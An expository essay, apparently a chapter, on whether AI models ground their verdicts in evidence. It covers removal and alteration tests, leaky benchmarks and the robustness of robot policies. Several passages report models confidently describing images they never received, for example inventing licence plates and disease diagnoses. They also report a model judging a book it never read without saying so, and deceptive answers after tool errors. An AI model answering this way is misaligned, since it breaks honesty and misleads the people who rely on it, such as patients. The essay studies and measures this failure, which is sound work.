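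Cappelen and Dever's reply to the "just an X" objection succeeds against anyone who thinks that describing the mechanism settles the matter. Their argument is weaker when it moves from answering a question to knowing the answer. Agent A, which passes every pump without reading a sensor, answers "sound" when someone asks about pump 37. That is an answer in the ordinary sense, but even if the pump is sound, the agent did not know it. The step from answering to knowing is usually safe with people, because those who answer well have usually found out. The dispute is over whether it is also safe with models. Cappelen and Dever offer their observations as evidence rather than proof, and they could say that agent A at least has a belief about the pump, but the pump's owner needs an agent that knows whether it is sound.

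Very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, which *Understanding AI* gives as a general reason for caution. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in a table. Nobody could build one because the table would be too large. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ messages of only ten tokens. A model that converses well must therefore be doing something other than looking up whole replies, but the conversation alone does not show what.

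### Understanding in kinds and degrees

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use such research to argue that there are several kinds of understanding, and that a model can have some of them while also relying on shallow tricks. They treat understanding as a grasp of connections and distinguish its kinds by what a model connects.

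*Conceptual understanding* connects the different appearances of one thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of internal activity, called a feature, for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The feature responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature therefore influenced what the model wrote. Researchers still debate how reliably this method finds the features that a model really uses, so experiments that change a feature and observe the effect are stronger evidence than a feature's label alone.

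A model with *state-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts and, in the more demanding form, tracks those facts as they change. Othello-GPT, a small model that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves, kept an internal record of the board. When researchers edited that record, the model chose moves that were legal on the edited board. Beckmann and Queloz caution that a fully visible board of 64 squares is much easier to track than the wider world.

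*Principled understanding* replaces many separate facts with the rule behind them. The best example is a small network that learned to add modulo 113, which is like adding on a clock with 113 hours, so 55 + 71 gives 13 (126 − 113). The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new ones rose to nearly 100%, because a penalty on large parameters favoured a compact solution over a memorised table.

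Researchers worked out what the network had learned. It treated each number as a rotation around a circle and added numbers by adding their rotations. To add a and b, it in effect gave each possible answer c this score:

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. The whole number k sets how many times the circle turns as the numbers run from 0 to 113. With k = 1, the answers 12 and 14 score 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer, 13. With k = 2, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 69 and 70. The network combined about five values of k, and only the correct answer scored 1 on all of them. This rule gives the answer to sums the network had never seen, which a table of examples could not do.

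The network's success on new sums is strong evidence that it had found a rule. This counts as understanding under Beckmann and Queloz's definition, but Smith, who requires a stake in the outcome, would call it reckoning.

Larger models seldom rely on one mechanism. When a version of Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59, one mechanism estimated a total near 92 while others worked out the final digits, and together they produced 95. When it completed a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays, one mechanism made sports in general more likely as answers and another linked the player's name to basketball. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix". The mechanisms range from general rules to memorised passages and run in parallel with little central control.

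A model can have a mechanism that reasons correctly and still answer wrongly because other mechanisms interfere. Researchers found a mechanism that correctly processed the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms responded to whether its content was plausible. As a result, models were less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruit. An agent could fail in the same way if it can interpret an unusual test result but gives a more familiar answer instead.

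Some evidence suggests that recalling facts and using supplied material depend partly on different parts of a model. Merullo and colleagues, whose work Beckmann and Queloz describe, separated the parameters that matter across many kinds of input from those that matter only for particular ones. Removing the more specialised parameters made the model worse at reciting memorised text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely preserved its logical reasoning and its ability to answer questions from a supplied text. The separation was incomplete, and the result doesn't show which ability an intact model uses when either could supply an answer.

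On this view, anyone asking whether a model understands should name a task. The same model may apply a rule to one problem and recite an answer to the next, and often it does some of both. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that success across many tasks is a weaker reason to trust a model than to trust a person, because it doesn't show whether the model used general principles or a collection of shortcuts.

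### Ignoring the X-ray

None of these arguments shows that an agent has examined the case in front of it. Suppose a doctor gives a model an X-ray and a note saying that an 80-year-old patient has fallen and has a painful wrist, and the model reports a fracture. Many patients like this one have fractures, so the model could have reached its verdict from the note alone. Its word "fracture" may well refer to fractures even if it ignored the image, just as an agent can refer to pump 37 without checking it.

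The function that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe doesn't close this gap. A diseased heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to pump. Likewise, a state can have the function of tracking fractures but contribute nothing to the report on this wrist. The chain in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* has a similar limit, because everything up to the parameters was in place before the patient fell. Information about this wrist can therefore enter only at the internal state.

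The same paper gives a simplified formula for a model's choice of words, which shows what the X-ray would have to do. The score of a word w is

⟨u, e_w⟩ + b_w

Here u is the vector for the model's internal state just before it writes the word. The vector e_w and the number b_w belong to the word itself, and training fixes both. The angle brackets mean that the model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The lead of "fracture" over "normal" is therefore

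⟨u, e_fracture − e_normal⟩ + (b_fracture − b_normal)

Only u can differ from one patient to the next, so the X-ray can affect this choice only by changing u in a way that changes one word's lead over the other. A model could carry detailed information about the image in u and still give the same verdict, because the change in u hardly affects that lead. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the image can also affect u through that text.

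### What each view predicts

Researchers can compare these views by running removal and alteration tests, giving the agent evidence that contradicts what it would otherwise conclude, or examining its internal activity. The philosophers mostly did not write with these tests in mind, so the table sets out the results that each view makes likely.

| View | Evidence removed | World altered | Evidence contradicts the agent | Internal activity examined |
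|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents only imitate judgement | Verdicts on typical cases stay much the same | Verdicts follow familiar wording more than the altered fact | The agent repeats the usual answer or goes along with the latest text | Associations between words, with no organised record of the situation |
| Words refer, but understanding is a separate matter | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | States that carry information about things and affect the output |
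| Agents have full cognition | The agent lowers its confidence or says it can't tell | Verdicts usually follow, with some mistakes | The agent usually revises its belief, though it may be stubborn, as people are | No particular mechanism |
| Understanding mixes with shallower mechanisms | Accuracy falls on some tasks and hardly changes on others | Verdicts follow in some cases and not in others | The result depends on which mechanism prevails | Organised records and general rules alongside shortcuts |

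The imitation row gives a testable version of that view. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would still call an agent an imitator if its verdicts followed every change in the world, so no result in the first three columns could refute them. Cappelen and Dever's view is also hard to refute, because people ignore evidence too. It would be hard to defend if agents regularly reported findings from images they had never received, with no loss of confidence.

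The mixed view fits almost any pattern of successes and failures unless its supporters say in advance where the failures should occur. They can use Beckmann and Queloz's account to predict this. Training preserves whatever improves a model's predictions, so models should rely on shortcuts where the usual answer is nearly always right. An agent that inspects pumps should therefore be most likely to ignore the sensor on a pump that looks typical, including the rare one that is about to fail.

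## Whether the judgement stays the same when the evidence is removed

In a removal test, researchers run the same tasks with and without the evidence. An agent that relies on the evidence should make worse judgements without it, or at least report that something is missing. Most published tests remove the images from questions about images, or hide documents from an agent that searches for them.

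### Running the test

*Mirage Probes* (2026) runs a model M on a question q with an image x, written M(x, q), and without the image, written M(∅, q). It labels the answers by comparing the two runs, then trains probes to predict the labels from the model's internal activity. For the comparison to be fair, only the evidence should differ between the runs.

Researchers can compare the accuracy of the two runs, the individual answers, and the explanations. Accuracy alone can hide many changes in the answers. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with images and 60 without. Removing the images may have turned 20 correct answers wrong and changed nothing else. Or it may have turned 40 correct answers wrong and 20 wrong answers correct, which means 60 questions were affected. Researchers can also check whether the explanations mention that the images are missing.

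When researchers remove a file to test whether a model relies on what it shows, they also have to remove the same information from the rest of the prompt. In *CueClash* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered 600 questions about how objects in a picture are arranged in three dimensions. It scored 85.7% with the picture. Without the picture, it scored 50.3% from the text of the question alone and 86.3% when it also received exact measurements from the picture as text. A researcher who removed the picture but left those measurements in the prompt would have wrongly concluded that the model did not need to know what the picture showed.

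### Images that were never there

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 questions about images without attaching the images. The questions covered 20 subjects, from chest X-rays to licence plates, and a typical one was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" They call an answer a *mirage* if the model describes an image it never received and gives no sign of doubt. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. Adding an instruction, common in evaluations, to rely on "the visual evidence in the data" raised the rate to 90–100% for most of them.

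The answers were often specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported the text of a Texas licence plate and exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. Asadi and colleagues distinguish mirages from ordinary hallucinations, in which a model adds false details to something it did receive. In a mirage, the model answers as if it had received the missing evidence, and its answer may even be correct.

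The measurement is somewhat rough. GPT-5 judged all the answers, including its own, by looking for any mention of a missing image or of uncertainty, so a one-word answer with no description would count as a mirage. The models noticed the missing image more often in the companies' chat products than through the programming interface that developers use, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt largely removed this advantage.

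In medicine, the invented images tended to show disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a mole, a heart trace, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide, 200 times each, without attaching any images. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common answers, but diseases together outnumbered them. Frequent diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The prompt stated that there was one attachment and asked for a final diagnosis, which encouraged the model to give a diagnosis. The same thing could happen in practice if an upload fails after the software has told the model that a file is attached.

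Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, suggest that models so often report disease when the image is missing because they fill in the image that their training makes most likely for the question. People mostly collect and publish medical images that show something noteworthy, so the most likely image of a mole is a worrying one.

### Why training allows it

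Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way developers train models on images. The model sees an image and a question, and training rewards it for giving a high probability to the correct answer. The advantage that a perfect user of images has over a model that makes the best possible use of the question alone is

β = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the answer A for someone who knows only the question Q, and the second is what remains once they also see the image V. If the image determines the answer, β is 0.47 bits when the question alone makes one of two answers 90% likely, and 2 bits when it leaves four answers equally likely. A model therefore gains little in training from learning to use images when the answers are easy to guess from the questions.

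Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so models never practise declining to answer. When Ahmed and colleagues trained one small model further on matching images alone, its mirage rate on blank and wrong images rose from 45% to 96%. They then trained ten small open models on examples that paired each question with its own image, a blank image and two wrong images, and taught the models to decline when the image was blank or wrong. Mirage rates fell from 45–88% to 3–18%, but the models sometimes declined when the image was valid. Across four training runs, one model declined on 3.5–25% of valid images.

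Wrong images of the right kind remained the hardest case. After training, that model still treated about 24% of them as if they were the correct images, compared with 0.4% of blank ones. An agent that notices when an X-ray is missing may therefore still diagnose a patient from someone else's X-ray.

Newer models don't necessarily do better. OpenAI deleted the charts from a set of questions about charts and measured how often its models answered anyway. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.1 answered 34% of the time. GPT-5.2 answered 89% of the time when the prompt demanded a strict format, such as a single integer, and 54% when the format was lenient. OpenAI says the newer model prioritized the format instruction over admitting that it couldn't answer. That does not explain the rise from 34% to 54% under the lenient format.

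OpenAI also gave both models questions that required web browsing and made every call to the browsing tool return an error. The models gave deceptive answers only about 9% of the time. Part of the difference may be that an agent can learn from an error message that it has no evidence, while a missing image produces no such message.

In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3, on 19,004 pairs of questions and images. The image matched the question in a quarter of the pairs and was black or unrelated in the rest. A mirage is an answer to a question that the model should have declined because the image didn't match. Miah and colleagues report mirages as a share of all pairs, so the highest possible rate is 75%. The models' rates ranged from 57.3% to 75.0%, which means that even the model with the lowest rate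 answered about 76% of the questions it should have declined.

### How much accuracy survives

Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from six benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models. They define the *mirage score* as a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. A model that scores 60% without images and 80% with them has a mirage score of 75%. The four models tested this way, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

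The score gives credit for luck. On questions with four options, random guessing gets 25% right, so a model that guessed with and without images would have a mirage score of 1. Subtracting the chance rate from both figures corrects for this:

(60 − 25) / (80 − 25) = 0.64

Correcting for guessing can reverse the conclusion. Claude Opus 5.5's results in *CueClash* give a mirage score of 50.3 / 85.7 = 0.59, which suggests that more than half of the model's performance doesn't depend on the picture. If each question has two equally likely answers, the corrected score is 0.01.

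Asadi and colleagues give the counts needed to work out the score for three models on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 medical questions with five options each:

| Model | Right without images | Right with images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |

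Asadi and colleagues write that every model scored more without the images than it gained from them. Gemini 3 Pro's figures contradict this, because it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them. The counts come from a later part of the study, which may have used separate runs. Of the three models, Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate with images and the least accurate without them, so it depended most on them on this benchmark.

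The researchers trained a small text-only model to test how well questions about X-rays could be answered without the images. They used a version of Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters and 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On questions it had not seen, the model beat all the large models that had the X-rays, and it beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. Its written explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

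This result seriously discredits the benchmark, but it is not evidence that large models ignore X-rays. The small model was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source and had learned which answers tend to go with which wording, while the radiologists had no such training. The model would be useless in a clinic, because its only information about the patient would come from the question.

GPT-5.1 also scored lower on all three benchmarks tested when it was told that the images were missing. Asadi and colleagues gave it the same questions without images in two runs. In one run they didn't mention that the image was missing. In the other they told the model that they had removed it and asked for its best guess. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, the model did better without the warning in 23 subjects and worse in 5.

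Asadi and colleagues think that when the model answers as if an image were there, it uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when it is told to guess the most likely answer. They did not examine the model's internal activity, and the instruction to guess may simply have changed how it weighed the options. Either way, researchers who tell a model to guess will underestimate how many questions it can answer without the image.

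### Leaky questions and ignored images

A model may stay accurate without the evidence because the test is badly made. If the wording of a question gives away the answer, even a model that studies every image carefully will do well without the images. A model that can report a fracture from the doctor's note alone may still examine the X-ray when it has one. Asadi and colleagues accept this and say they do not claim that models never use images. *Mirage Probes* likewise treats its comparison as indirect evidence, because nobody can tell from an answer alone whether the model used an image that was present.

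Ahmed and colleagues' results support this objection, because the same models depended heavily on images in one benchmark and hardly at all in another. They gave 4,751 questions from ten benchmarks to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without images. On MedXpertQA-MM, which has medical questions, the images raised average accuracy by only about one percentage point, to 43%. On DocVQA, which has questions about scanned documents, they raised it from 12% to 89%. Without the images, the models declined to answer 43% of the DocVQA questions but only 3% of the medical ones.

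The test conditions also affect the result. Ahmed and colleagues limited most models to very short answers, which left little room for reasoning, and GPT-5.5 often returned nothing. When Asadi and colleagues let Gemini 3 Pro reason at length, it gained about 40 points from the images in MedXpertQA-MM. The one-point gain therefore does not show that the benchmark's images are useless.

Current models can also follow an image that goes against their expectations. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon on pictures that conflict with normal expectations, and Gemini 4 Argon followed the picture in about 95% of cases. A model that answered only from stored knowledge would have failed nearly all of them.

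The objection does not explain the mirages themselves. The wording of a multiple-choice question can give away the right option, but it can't supply the number on a licence plate that was never photographed. A model that gives such a number has failed to detect that the evidence is missing, even if it uses evidence well when it has some. This counts against the view that agents have beliefs and knowledge much as people do, since on that view an agent without evidence would probably say it can't tell. The large differences between benchmarks fit better with the view that models mix understanding with shortcuts.

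### Cleaning the benchmarks

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy that they call B-Clean. It works as follows:

1. Give every model in the comparison every question without its image.
2. Delete each question that at least one model answers correctly.
3. Compare the models, with images, on the questions that remain.

An optional step is to train a text-only model on the deleted questions and delete whatever else it can answer. The researchers left this step out when they applied B-Clean to three benchmarks with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. B-Clean removed about three-quarters of the questions from each benchmark, and accuracy on the rest was usually much lower. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

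B-Clean also deletes many sound questions, because models sometimes guess correctly. Three models choosing at random from five options would get at least one correct answer on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of questions, and adding more models raises that share. For 61% of the multiple-choice questions in Ahmed and colleagues' study, at least one of the five models answered correctly without the image, but five models guessing at random would have reached 70%. The figure was 17.5% for open-ended questions, excluding yes/no ones, which is better evidence of leaks because a lucky guess is much less likely without options.

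The low scores afterwards are partly a result of the selection. A model that gave the same answers with and without images would score zero on the remaining questions, because B-Clean deletes every question the model got right. The remaining questions may also be harder in general. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend B-Clean only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning, and do not treat the scores as absolute measures.

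The ranking of the models also changed on two of the three benchmarks, but both changes were small. On MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 moved ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 41.1% to 39.1% on 514 questions, and on MMMU-Pro it fell behind, 67.1% to 68.2% on 428. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Researchers could keep more of the sound questions by asking every question several times without the image and deleting only those that models answer correctly more often than chance.

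### Search agents that already know the answer

Agents that search the web have to find their own evidence, but they may already know the answer before they search. *LiveBrowseComp* (Fan et al., 2026) reports three diagnostic tests of this, mostly on BrowseComp, a benchmark of obscure questions that should take a long search to answer. One question asks for a place of learning that held a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003, among other clues.

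The researchers first removed all the search tools. They gave six models four attempts at each question and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of BrowseComp this way, and Kimi K2.6 solved 62% of its Chinese counterpart. The average across four benchmarks was 38.9%. This measure is generous, since a model with a 14% chance of success on every attempt would solve about 45% of questions. But even 14% is a lot to answer from memory, because people need hours of searching to answer these questions, if they can answer them at all.

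In the next test, the agents could search a fixed collection of documents from which the researchers had removed everything that supported the correct answers. Irrelevant documents remained, along with "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help. Every model did worse than it had with no tools, and the average score fell from 26.1% to 6.2%. MiniMax M2.5 fell furthest, to 8.0%. Kimi K2.6 fell from 25.5% to 2.3%.

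Fan and colleagues then examined the traces of searches in which the supporting documents were available. They checked whether each query's key information had first appeared in a document or in the model's own reasoning. More than half of the queries came from the model's reasoning, and the share grew as the search went on. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports a share of 70–80% towards the end. When an agent retrieved a document that supported the answer, the evidence appeared in its reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds only 25–32% of the time.

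Fan and colleagues call this pattern *intrinsic knowledge dependence*. An agent thinks of a likely answer and then searches for confirmation, instead of working one out from what it finds. The origin of the queries is weak evidence for this by itself, since a good detective also starts with a suspicion and looks for facts to test it. The failure to use supporting documents is stronger evidence, although an agent could have returned to a document after more than three rounds.

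### Why a fruitless search did harm

An agent that remembered the right answer could have ignored the useless documents and given that answer anyway. Fan and colleagues' explanation is that the search led agents astray. On this account, an agent that has thought of the right answer looks for support and finds none. It rephrases the query a few times, then drops that answer for another that the misleading documents seem to favour.

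The instructions may also account for part of the drop. In the run without tools, the prompt told models to commit to an answer and make their "best educated guess" when uncertain. The default prompt for search agents told them to cross-check credible sources and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that followed the search prompt might remember an answer, fail to confirm it and decline to give it. The scoring would count that as a failure, though a careful researcher would do the same. To separate the two explanations, researchers could use the same instructions in both runs and count how many wrong answers came from the misleading documents.

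Both explanations imply that the search affected the agents' answers. If agents had relied on memory alone, they would have kept their 26% when the search was blocked. The blocked search therefore shows that agents handle a lack of support badly, at least when the documents they do find are misleading, rather than that they ignore what they retrieve.

### Facts under 90 days old

Researchers can also leave the evidence available and ask questions that an agent can't answer from stored knowledge alone. Fan and colleagues' LiveBrowseComp has 335 such questions, each depending on at least one fact from the 90 days before they built the set. They drew on databases of news, films, games, sports, earthquakes and software vulnerabilities, and excluded events that had attracted worldwide attention. One question in their annotation guide asks for the title of an eight-minute film from March 2026,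 one of whose production companies shares its name with a method of budgeting. Other people checked that no older source gave each answer and that nobody could find it within 30 minutes.

Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools, the 11 models scored between 28.0 and 43.2% on the new questions, compared with 51.4 to 77.3% on BrowseComp. DeepSeek V3.2 dropped the least, by about 14 points, and Seed 2.0 dropped the most, by about 36. GLM 5.1 led the open models on BrowseComp with 68.0% but scored 33.9% on the new questions. That was below DeepSeek V3.2, which had come last on BrowseComp.

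Harder questions could have caused the same drop, so the researchers had people who hadn't written any of the questions try both sets. These people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, and took about as long over each. Memory therefore probably explains much of the models' advantage on BrowseComp. It may not explain all of it, because the agents used a single search service, which may cover obscure recent pages less well than older ones.

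The same figures are also good evidence that agents can find things out. The models knew almost none of the answers beforehand, so nearly all their correct answers must have depended on what they retrieved. The best model, GPT-5.4, solved 43.2% of the questions, more than the people did. Some of the newer models that have since replaced it may have learned the answers in training, so a fair test of them would need new questions.

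### The Doctor Fry question

Sometimes the evidence is missing because it was never online. *Doctor Fry*, Derek Winterbottom's biography of an English headmaster, was published in 1977 with a print run of 2,000, and apparently nobody has digitised it. In 2026, someone with a copy told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that they were reading it and asked what it thought of Winterbottom's description of Fry's cricketing abilities.

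The model searched the web and found a school register that listed Fry in the cricket team in 1869 and 1870. It then judged Winterbottom's description "slightly generous" and attributed this to the biographer's admiration for Fry. The tester tried the question at several levels of reasoning effort, and the model never mentioned that it had no access to the book. When the tester also asked it to be humble and make no unsupported claims, the model admitted this only at the low setting. At the others, it mostly just described its conclusions as more tentative.

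The answer was partly grounded. The model's report of Fry's place in the team depended on a real register, and would presumably have been different if the register had been different. Its judgement of Winterbottom's description could not depend on the description, because the model had never seen it. A reader who checked the cited register would find it accurate and might therefore trust the rest of the answer.

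The test is one question about one book. The tester has kept the passage unpublished to reuse the question on later models, so outsiders can't check the tester's judgement that the model got almost everything about the description wrong. The wording may also have misled the model, since a person who says they are reading a book seems to want to discuss it. Finally, the tester asked the question only without the chapter. A complete removal test would also ask it with the chapter provided, to see whether the model still calls Winterbottom generous.

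## Whether the judgement follows when the world is changed

Damaging a bearing in pump 37 should change a grounded agent's verdict. A thorough alteration test also includes a change that doesn't affect the pump's condition, such as painting the casing green, after which the verdict should stay the same.

### Changes that should matter and changes that shouldn't

The agent decides a case in its original form and in two altered versions. One version has a change that calls for a different decision, and the other has an irrelevant change. The agent passes if it makes the new correct decision after the relevant change and keeps its original decision after the irrelevant one.

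A good test includes both changes that should affect the verdict and changes that shouldn't. If an agent changes its verdict after 60% of the relevant changes and 55% of the irrelevant ones, it is mostly reacting to the fact that something is different. Models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so researchers should run the unaltered case several times to see how often the verdict changes anyway.

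Removal tests can mislead in two ways that alteration tests avoid. An agent may need its camera but not use it to find the object that matters, so covering the lens would ruin its performance and make it seem more observant than it is. An agent may also rely on one source of information and have another in reserve, so removing the first changes nothing. In an alteration test, the agent keeps a full set of evidence, and the researcher knows which decision the altered fact calls for.

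Robots are the clearest case because a simulator can move one can of soup while keeping everything else the same, and the robot's arm movement shows what it decided.

### Soup cans in a simulator

LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as picking up a can of alphabet soup and putting it in a basket. Researchers use it to test vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce arm movements. Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from images and text, then train it to copy human demonstrations, of which LIBERO supplies 50 for each task. Many models succeed more than 90% of the time. However, *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test repeats the training tasks, with starting positions that differ too little for a person to notice. A model can therefore score well by repeating a movement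 it has copied.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change, made one at a time. The table gives the success rates of three of the models.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Camera moved | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Arm starts in a different pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
| Instruction reworded | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
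| Different lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Different background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Noise in the images | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Objects moved or added | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |

Even modest changes could reduce success from about 95% to below 30%. UniVLA failed almost every time when the camera was moved, even though the task and the movement it requires stayed the same. π0 rarely succeeded from a new starting pose, which does require a different movement.

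Fei and colleagues also ran a removal test by turning every camera image black. Success fell to nearly zero, so the models did depend on the images. But success also dropped sharply when the researchers moved the object the robot had to pick up, while adding other objects to the scene made little difference to several models. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had learned where the target usually is rather than how to recognise it, although the black-image test alone would have suggested the opposite.

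### Reaching for the old place

A robot that fails to grasp a moved object may have seen that it moved but lacked the skill to reach it. The arm movements Zhou and colleagues recorded count against this explanation. They told a model to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with a can of soup, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, it reached to where the bottle usually stood and grasped at the air. It even picked up the dressing when the instruction was "xxx".

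Zhou and colleagues then tested three models while changing the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings. OpenVLA and π0 scored zero whenever objects changed places or the task changed. The newer π0.5 did best, but its highest score in these tests was 38%, on one group of tasks with changed positions.

The average score hides this collapse. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, separate the changes that leave the old movement correct from those that require a new one:

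| Model | All changes | Appearance or wording | Position or task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 52% | 95% | 0% |
| π0 | 44% | 90% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 53% | 96% | 11% |

OpenVLA's 52% combines success in nearly every case where the robot could repeat a learned movement with failure in every case where it couldn't. The first column also includes changes to the surroundings, which gave mixed results.

The scores for changed tasks may be too low. The benchmark's software takes the instruction from a file name, which stays the same when the task changes. Depending on how a team ran the test, the robot may have received the old instruction and lost marks for following it. Singh and Kanjilal cite a re-evaluation in which π0.5 received the new instructions and succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 1% on the leaderboard. The tests that moved objects don't have this problem, because their instructions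 were still correct.

### Acting on the scene alone

Rewording the instruction lowered success less in LIBERO-Plus than most other changes did. This could mean that the models understood language well, or that they made little use of the instruction. To find out, Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, and OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of the four groups of tasks. They then changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", with both items in the scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot still tended to go for the soup.

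Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, found that π0.5 succeeded 50% of the time with a blank instruction. They think that images contain so much more detail than a short instruction that the model learns to act on the scene alone. Their correction gives each possible action a this score:

s(a | o, ∅) + γ × [s(a | o, l) − s(a | o, ∅)]

Here s(a | o, l) is the model's own score for the action, given the images o and the instruction l, and ∅ stands for no instruction. The part in square brackets is what the instruction adds to the score, and setting γ above 1 gives it more weight.

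With the correction, π0.5 succeeded 70% of the time when the instruction was blank, which Zhan and colleagues count as an improvement. But a blank instruction doesn't specify what the user wants, so this success shows only that the task can be guessed from the scene. A better test is to give the robot new instructions. When these combined familiar objects in new ways, the correction made little difference to the average success rate, which was 48% with it and 50% without.

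Similar failures occur outside simulators. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, taught real robots to rotate a carrot and to move a banana back by five centimetres, then asked them to rotate the banana. Only the pairing of object and skill was new. π0.5 and another model, OTTER, were nearly perfect on the original pairs but failed on the new one. The researchers' own model, which receives the object's location and the name of the skill separately, could rotate the banana.

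### Training on varied layouts

Singh and Kanjilal blame the demonstrations. If the soup is in nearly the same spot in every demonstration, looking for it barely helps the model during training. Ahmed and colleagues made a similar argument about image questions whose answers are easy to guess.

To train their own model, RageVLA, Singh and Kanjilal moved and rotated the objects in LIBERO's demonstrations and calculated a new arm movement to match:

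T̃ₑ = T̃ₒ Tₒ⁻¹ Tₑ

Tₑ gives the gripper's position and orientation at one moment of the human demonstration, and Tₒ gives the object's. The product Tₒ⁻¹Tₑ describes the gripper relative to the object. Multiplying this by T̃ₒ, the object's new position and orientation, gives the gripper's new position and orientation. If the soup moves 10 cm to the left, the grasp does too. The researchers ran every new movement in the simulator and kept only those that completed the task, which left 132,610 for training. They also moved tasks to other rooms and tables, and had a language model write 20 paraphrases of each instruction.

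One part of RageVLA finds the objects in the camera image and lists their positions, usually to within a few millimetres. Another part chooses the arm's movements using this list, condensed versions of the images and instruction, and the arm's state. RageVLA contains no large language model and is far smaller than OpenVLA, but it succeeded in 55% of the tests that changed positions or tasks, compared with 11% for π0.5.

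These successes could still have come from more memorised movements. Singh and Kanjilal therefore altered the list of objects while leaving the camera images correct. In one version they removed the list, and in another they gave each object another's position and orientation.

| What RageVLA received | Success, original layout | Success, objects swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Correct list | 0.965 | 0.965 |
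| No list | 0.965 | 0.69 |
| List with shuffled positions | 0.215 | 0.03 |

Removing the list made no difference to RageVLA in the original layout, but shuffling the positions reduced its success to 0.215. This shows that the model followed the list whenever it had one and used its other inputs when it didn't, which the removal test alone would not have revealed. It also followed the list when the images contradicted it, whereas Smith's engineer suspects the gauge when a reading makes no sense.

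In a second check, the researchers moved the target itself. After a shift of 28 cm along one axis of the table, RageVLA still succeeded in 86.5% of attempts and π0.5 in 10.5%. After the same shift along the other axis, RageVLA succeeded in 49.5% and π0.5 in 7%. The two models learned from different data and differ in design, so the comparison can't show whether the data or the design made RageVLA better. All the tests were in simulation, with a single training run.

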